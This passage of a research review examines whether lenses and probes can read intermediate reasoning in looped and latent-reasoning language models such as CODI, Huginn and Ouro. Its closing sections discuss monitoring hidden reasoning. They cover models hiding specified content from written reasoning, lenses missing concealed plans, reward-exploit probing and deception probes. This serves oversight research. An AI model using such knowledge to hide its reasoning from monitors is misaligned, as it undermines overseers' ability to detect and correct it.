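Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. As a control, they trained a GPT-2 model that has the same number of extra positions as CODI but fills them with learned placeholder tokens and feeds nothing back. The logit lens found correct intermediate values more often in the control than in CODI, although the control solved only 26.4% of GSM8K problems and CODI solved 41.8%. So decodable intermediate values do not require CODI's feedback, and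 having more of them does not make a model more accurate.

Aswal and colleagues also report that the match between each latent step and the written step with the same number falls sharply along the sequence. They take this as evidence against an ordered scratchpad, but the measure is too strict to support that conclusion. In the team problem, "8" appears at the third vector and "16" at the fifth. This is the right order, but the example would score zero because neither step number matches.

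Results on longer chains are stronger evidence against the idea that CODI reasons in steps. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* trained a three-layer CODI model on the polynomial task with modulus 50. With two steps, the intermediate state was decodable at all six latent positions, with average probabilities between 0.36 and 0.71. With three steps, both intermediate states were decodable. With four to 31 steps, only the last one or two were, and raising the number of latent steps to up to 20 did not make the earlier ones decodable. With prime moduli, where early states stay relevant, accuracy dropped sharply and the intermediate states could no longer be decoded.

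All this work is at an early stage. Cywinski and colleagues describe theirs as a time-limited sprint, and their templates all have exactly two intermediate values. Liang and colleagues trained only one model per configuration, so they don't know how much their results depend on the random start.

### Why Huginn might look different

Lu and colleagues found no comparable order in Huginn. Their experiment differs from the others in several ways at once:

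| | MR-Loop and DR-Loop | CODI on Llama | Huginn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problems decoded | up to 29 steps | word problems with two intermediate values | sums with one intermediate value |
| Training | one puzzle type, final answers only | maths and common-sense questions with written solutions | 800 billion tokens of general text |
| Size | three layers, 256 numbers per state | 1 billion parameters | 3.5 billion parameters |
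| Positions read | the answer and every relation | every latent step | the last position only |

Training on written solutions can't be essential for readable intermediate steps, because MR-Loop never received an intermediate state and still shows every one. MR-Loop also repeats layers at a single position, so that doesn't hide the steps either. The shortcut with modulus 50 doesn't work for (2×3)+1, because adding 1 to different products always gives different results over ordinary whole numbers, so the 6 stays relevant. Size is harder to rule out, because nobody has trained a model as large as Huginn on puzzles like these.

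The choice of position could explain the contrast. If Huginn handles sums as DR-Loop handles relations, the 6 would appear at the closing bracket and the last position would show little besides the answer. The small models are not a firm basis for predicting whether it does, because Huginn has re-injection like MR-Loop and random iteration counts like DR-Loop.

Training could also explain it. A graph with eight relations per entity allows more than 800 billion different 11-step questions, so a model can't memorise the answers and has to learn the steps. Sums of three one-digit numbers allow fewer than 20,000 questions, and Huginn gets most of its test set wrong. On such sums it may resemble Kohli and colleagues' model early in training, which produced memorised answers with no decodable intermediate step. In that case, there would be no intermediate steps for a lens to decode at any position.

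Decoding R3 and R4 at every position of Lu and colleagues' 67 problems would help decide between these explanations. If "6" rose at the closing bracket of (2×3)+1, and "8" at that of (2×4)−1, the original test would have examined the wrong position.

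## Whether the model uses what a lens decodes

In the small looped transformers, swapping one entity for another partway through a run usually redirected the rest of the path, so the models were using the entities the lens decoded. Most of the readings from Huginn and Ouro are only observations. For example, Ouro's middle layers decode to "Italy", but the model might have given the same answer without it.

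A decoded word can support three claims, and each needs its own evidence. For the "6" in (2×3)+1, they are:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
| --- | --- |
| The state contains a 6 that a lens can decode | "6" ranks above other digits that suit the prompt equally well |
| The model uses the 6 | Removing it makes "7" less likely, and removing an unrelated digit does not |
| The 6 is a step in the calculation | Replacing it with an 8 changes the answer to 9, if the replacement happens before the model adds the 1 |

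The second claim can be true without the third. A model that computes in parallel might use "close to 6" as one of several hints about the answer. Removing the hint would then make "7" less likely, but replacing it with "close to 8" would not reliably produce "9".

### Removing a concept

A Jacobian lens can edit a state as well as decode it. For a token with unembedding vector $u$, Wang and Reid compute the direction $d$ in which a push on the state raises the token's score most, on average, and then remove whatever the state $h$ contains along it:

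$$d = \frac{J_v^\top u}{\|J_v^\top u\|}, \qquad h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

If the direction for "6" is (1, 0), this turns the state (2, 1) into (0, 1).

They applied the edit at every token position. In Ouro it covered the middle layers of loops 2 to 4. In Huginn it covered the last three of four windows, where a window is the stretch of layers assigned to one lens. They then counted how many previously correct answers survived:

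| What they removed | Where | Ouro-2.6B (42 questions) | Huginn (28 questions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The concept the answer depends on | everywhere | 71% | 61% |
| The same concept | Ouro's loop 2, or Huginn's second-to-last window | 100% | 100% |
| The same concept | Ouro's loop 4, or Huginn's last window | 76% | 61% |
| The answer itself | everywhere | 19% | 0% |
| An unrelated word | everywhere | 100% | 100% |
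| The ten directions that best fit each state | everywhere | 0% | 4% |
| The same ten directions | Ouro's loop 2, or Huginn's second-to-last window | 14% | 96% |
| Ten random directions | everywhere | 88% | 93% |

Ouro lost 12 of its 42 correct answers when the relevant concept was removed, and Huginn lost 11 of its 28. Neither lost any when an unrelated word was removed. Ouro kept a larger share of its correct answers than Huginn (71% against 61%), but with so few questions the difference could easily be chance. These results are good evidence for the second claim but not for the third, because a model may take such a concept straight from the question instead of working it out.

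Even where the edit did not change the answer, the models may still have needed the concept, because a state can represent France along several directions and this edit removes only one of them.

Removing the concept from Ouro's loop 2 changed no answers, and Wang and Reid conclude that the later loops restore it, presumably from something the edit left in the states. But removing ten directions in the same layers left only 14% of the answers intact. A researcher who had tried only the first edit would have wrongly concluded that loop 2 contributes nothing the model needs.

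The ten-direction result is less specific than it looks. Wang and Reid chose the directions that best reconstruct each state, which probably often include the direction of the answer itself. Removing them also removed more of the state than removing ten random directions would. The control matches only the number of directions removed, and a better one would also match how much of the state is removed.

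In Huginn, even the wide edit had almost no effect in the second-to-last window. This agrees with the experiments on the re-injected prompt, in which the model recomputed its answer within a few iterations.

### Swapping one concept for another

Huginn looks very easy to edit in one of Wang and Reid's tests and almost impossible to edit in another. In the first, they replaced a concept that a model had already computed and was about to output. The new concept appeared among Huginn's top five tokens in 124 of 126 trials (98%), compared with 80% for Ouro.

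In the second test, Wang and Reid added a concept that the model had not been computing and checked whether the model could report it. With Huginn, none of the 97 concepts reached the top 100 tokens, although the strongest additions improved the median rank from 40,666 to 16,258. Ouro ranked the added concept first in 31% of cases. They attribute the difference to per-loop supervision, but only Ouro among their three models has it, and the models also differ in size, training data and design.

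Neither test provides much evidence about reasoning. Changing a word the model is about to output shows that the lens has the right direction for that word. An edit shows that a concept is a step in the model's reasoning only if it changes a conclusion the model draws from that concept.

Wang and Reid tested this with questions whose answer depends on an intermediate concept. Suppose the concept is France and the question asks for the capital. After a swap from France to Italy, the answer should change from Paris to Rome. They ran 192 such trials on each model:

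| Model and place of the swap | Answer changed as predicted |
| --- | --- |
| Ouro, loops 2 to 4 | 38% |
| Ouro, loop 2 only | 21% |
| Ouro, loop 3 only | 29% |
| Ouro, loop 4 only | 25% |
| Huginn, last three windows | 13% |
| Huginn, last window only | 13% |
| Huginn, second-to-last window only | 3% |

These rates would be low even if the models always used the concept, because Ouro answers only 66% of the underlying questions correctly without an edit, and Huginn 44%. Ouro's 38% is also close to the 42% that Wang and Reid measured for Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer ten times its size.

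Swaps failed for different reasons in different loops. When a swap in loop 2 failed, the new answer typically reached rank 7 at the end of that loop, then fell to rank 44 by the end of loop 4 as the original answer returned to rank 1. When a swap in loop 4 failed, the original answer was already at rank 1 as the loop began, and the new answer rose only to rank 11. Editing all three loops prevented the original answer from recovering, but doubling the edit's strength lowered the success rate from 38% to 7%.

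The success of a swap depended even more on the type of concept than on the loop. Swaps in loops 2 to 4 changed Ouro's answer as predicted in 33 of 48 trials with countries, 24 with animals, 16 with months and none with numbers. Swapping countries in loop 2 alone worked almost as well (31 of 48), so later loops do not always undo an early edit. Swapping numbers never worked in either looped model under any condition.

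The failure with numbers matters because much of the lens work on Huginn uses arithmetic. Number swaps may have failed because the directions for different numbers are too similar for a swap to have much effect. In Ouro, their average cosine similarity is 0.64, compared with 0.36 for countries. But the figure for months is 0.67, and their swaps sometimes worked. These edits provide no evidence that a decoded "6" acts as a step towards "7" in Huginn or Ouro.

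Two-hop questions, where the model needs one fact to look up another, give stronger evidence that Ouro uses what a lens decodes than that Huginn does. Swapping the linking concept changed the answer as predicted in 26 of 90 trials for Ouro and 5 of 90 for Huginn. Without edits, Ouro answered 43 of the 90 questions correctly and Huginn answered 25. Huginn outputs the name of a swapped concept almost every time but rarely gives the answer that should follow from it.

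### Looking up one fact to find another

Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, found better evidence of an intermediate result in Ouro without using a lens on the middle layers. Their prompts describe four people, four boxes and four colours in lines such as "Bob has box D" and "Box D contains blue", followed by a question about the colour in Bob's box. To answer, the model has to find Bob's box and then the colour inside it.

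After loop 1, both Ouro models could answer almost every question that needed only one of these facts. On the two-step question, Ouro-1.4B was right 58.3% of the time after loop 1 and 93.8% after loop 3. The larger model improved from 65.3% to 99.5%.

Mu and Wang traced much of this improvement to attention queries. At each layer, an attention head computes a *query*, a list of 128 numbers in Ouro, and compares it with *keys* at the current and earlier positions to determine which positions to fetch information from. That information comes from the *values* at those positions. Because all loops share weights, a researcher can insert a query from loop 3 at the same place in loop 1.

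They did this for every layer and head at the last position, and left all earlier positions in their loop-1 state. This corrected 90% of the questions that Ouro-1.4B got wrong after loop 1 and right after loop 3, and 97% of such questions for Ouro-2.6B. Queries from a different question corrected 24% and 21%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four colours. Moving the later keys and values of the two relevant facts instead corrected only 26% and 33%.

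The late queries might contain the colour itself, the box to look up, or merely a place in the text. To separate these, Mu and Wang moved queries between two scenes that asked about the same person, who had a different box in each. The first scene supplied the loop-3 queries, and the model answered the second scene after loop 1:

| Colour chosen in the second scene | What the queries would contain | Ouro-1.4B | Ouro-2.6B |
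| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The colour in the box that the person had in the first scene | the box | 45% | 48% |
| The answer to the first scene | the colour | 13% | 8% |
| The colour on the line where the first scene's answer stood | a place in the text | 26% | 35% |
| The second scene's own correct answer | nothing that changes the answer | 16% | 9% |

The most common result is the one expected if the model first identifies a box and then uses it to look up a colour. This comes close to the test for the third claim, since changing the intermediate result changed the final answer to match, but this result accounts for fewer than half of the answers. In Ouro-2.6B, position in the text also explains a good share of the answers, and Mu and Wang did not vary the order of the lines independently of the boxes.

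The experiments also did not show where the model works out which box is Bob's. In Ouro-1.4B, the improvement appeared only in the model's ranking of the four colours, because it never wrote out a colour after loop 1. On natural questions, the late queries helped less in Ouro-2.6B and not at all in Ouro-1.4B, and moving queries between questions did not redirect the answer to the other question's linking fact.

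Someone who decoded only the ends of Ouro's loops could easily mistake this case for gradual refinement, because among the four colours, a wrong one would lead after loop 1 and the right one after loop 3. The box would be hard to find at the loop ends because per-loop supervision trains Ouro to predict the colour there. The output head can't decode the queries directly either, because it takes 2,048 numbers and each query has 128.

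### What a lens can miss

A lens ranks single tokens, so it could show "Italy" but not "a country that used a different currency before 2002", unless a single token stood for that idea. A plan or a condition would often have no such token.

Jacobian lenses also miss content with little influence on later states, which Wang and Reid describe as content that isn't driving the next token. (The lens averages that influence over many passages, so a word can still be decodable in a prompt where it happens to play no part.)

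Two of Wang and Reid's tests probably ran into this problem. In one, they asked the models to bring an absent concept to mind. In Huginn, Ouro and Qwen, the lens decoded that concept no better than comparable concepts they hadn't asked for. The models may not have followed the instruction, or they may have held the concept in a form the lens could not decode.

In the other experiment, the researchers asked the models to remember blocks of 20 words and counted how many were decodable later. The lens found 2.4 words in Ouro, 1.8 in Huginn and 0.7 in the much larger Qwen. A different way of reading the same states raised the counts to 4.9, 3.6 and 2.0. Because the counts depend so much on the method, they are better evidence about the lens than about the models' memory.

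That second method also roughly shows how much of a state the decodable words cover. It rebuilds each state as a sum of lens directions for single tokens, adding the best-fitting tokens one at a time, up to 50. On average, this sum explains 10.2% of the state's variance in Huginn, 21.5% in Ouro and 4.3% in Qwen.

Some of the remaining 80–90% of the variance in the looped models could encode grammar or a token's position rather than hidden reasoning. Some would become decodable with more tokens, since the first 25 tokens give only 63% of Huginn's final figure and 78% of Ouro's. Variance also doesn't measure importance. Removing just ten directions from Ouro's states eliminated every correct answer. Still, the figures show that the decoded words don't capture everything in a state.

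### What was in the input all along

A successful reading can also mislead. In *When Depth Adds Nothing* (2026), Fatima trained a tiny recurrent-depth transformer, with 2.3 million parameters, on a task whose input sometimes leaked a way to get the reward. She then fitted linear probes, simple classifiers trained on hidden states, at every iteration to test whether they could detect the exploit.

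The iterations gave a monitor no information that it could not get from the prompt. The probes had an AUROC of 1.0 at every iteration. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. But probes on the model before its reinforcement learning also scored 1.0, as did probes on the input embeddings, which are computed before any iteration runs. A single bit recording whether the input contained the leak scored 0.99.

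Without those controls, a perfect score at every iteration would have looked like strong evidence that the loop was reasoning about the exploit. Fatima argues that every study using probes across iterations should include an input baseline, and it is sensible to include one in lens studies too. "Italy" passes the simplest version of this check because the word isn't in the riddle, but "boots" in loop 1 does not. For (2×3)+1, the baseline would measure how well the three numbers and two operations predict the decoded digit before the model has done any arithmetic.

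Fatima's result covers one very small model and an exploit that was visible in the input, so it does not show that probing iterations is useless in general. She expects iterations to matter for other kinds of exploit.

A model can also represent information relevant to a task, clearly enough for a lens to decode it, and still fail the task. Wang and Reid gave Huginn passages in different languages. The name of the language was among the top five decoded tokens every time the question made it relevant, and 62% of the time when it did not. Yet Huginn answered none of the eight questions about the passages' authors correctly.

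### Predicting whether an answer will be right

Overseers may not need the individual steps if hidden states show that the reasoning is going wrong. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this on a version of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking that was further trained with reinforcement learning. The model wrote out solutions to logic questions, and a linear probe received the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of each solution, before the model had stated an answer.

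The probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens. Part of the probe's performance could come from detecting question difficulty, since the model is more likely to get hard questions wrong. On another 1,164 questions, the model's confidence and simple features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the probe.

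Difficulty can't fully explain the probe's results, because when given one correct and one incorrect solution to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. However, a language model fine-tuned to judge the same 48 tokens of text did about as well, so an overseer could have obtained much of this information from the visible reasoning, without the hidden states.

Kirin's earlier version of the test used everything before a line marked "FINAL ANSWER". An audit found that 56% of the gradable answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe may have appeared to look ahead when it was only checking an answer the model had already given.

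A separate probe, trained to rank finished answers, became more accurate over the loops. At layer 8, it picked the best answer 40% of the time in loop 1, 56% in loop 2 and 63% in loop 3, compared with 28% for guessing. This is consistent with gradual refinement, but the probe produces only a score and doesn't show the steps.

Kirin also tried to use the signal during generation, by pushing states along directions taken from probes, branching from altered states, and giving more loops to questions that the probe marked as hard. None of these methods improved the answers. These failures leave the claim that Ouro uses the information without support, but they don't prove that Ouro ignores it, because other edits might work. Kirin therefore claims only that a probe can extract the signal, not that the model has access to it.

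### Monitoring reasoning that the model does not write down

This question became more urgent in December 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, reported that several properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). According to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

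One of those properties is the need to write out hard reasoning. According to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

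These results don't show that looping is the cause. Raschka treats the details of Astra's architecture as rumour. Astra's reported use of recurrent depth also doesn't imply that other leading models are looped. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, whom Kahn quotes, thinks written reasoning could become harder to monitor "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

If written reasoning becomes less complete, decoded iterations are an obvious thing to monitor instead, but a monitor would have to give more weight to finding a suspicious word than to finding none. A suspicious word that an input baseline can't explain is a good reason to investigate further, for example by removing or swapping the concept. An iteration that decodes to nothing meaningful is not evidence that no reasoning took place, because the content might take several tokens to express, lie in coordinates that the lens doesn't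 fit, be at another position or in a query, or have no effect yet on what the model is about to write.

That last possibility is a particular problem for safety. The reasoning overseers most want to catch may include a plan to do something later, and a Jacobian lens can miss a plan until it begins to influence the output.

Nobody has yet measured how often this would happen with deceptive reasoning in a looped model, and none of the following lens studies tested for such reasoning. Lu and colleagues decoded sums, Liang and colleagues decoded puzzles, and the studies of CODI used mathematical problems. Wang and Reid's eleven families of experiments cover reporting, memory and the use of concepts. Olszowiec and colleagues came closest to a safety test because they included harmful requests, but they measured when predictions settled and whether random noise disrupted refusals. Wang, Balappanawar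 and Zhang told looped models to hide things, but monitored the written reasoning instead of decoding the iterations.

Research on detecting deception from hidden states has instead relied on probes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on a wide range of falsehoods and tested them on quite different material, including models that lied about a hidden goal. It cites evidence that models represent different forms of deception differently, or along many directions at once. Checking a lens's output for a single word such as "lie" would be poorly suited to detecting such varied representations.

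Researchers could test this directly on a recurrent-depth model by training Ouro or Huginn to conceal a known goal, then comparing lenses and probes on the iterations with a baseline that uses only the prompt and the written text. If the lenses or probes recovered the goal and the baseline did not, swapping the decoded goal for a different one would show whether the decoded content was guiding the model's behaviour.
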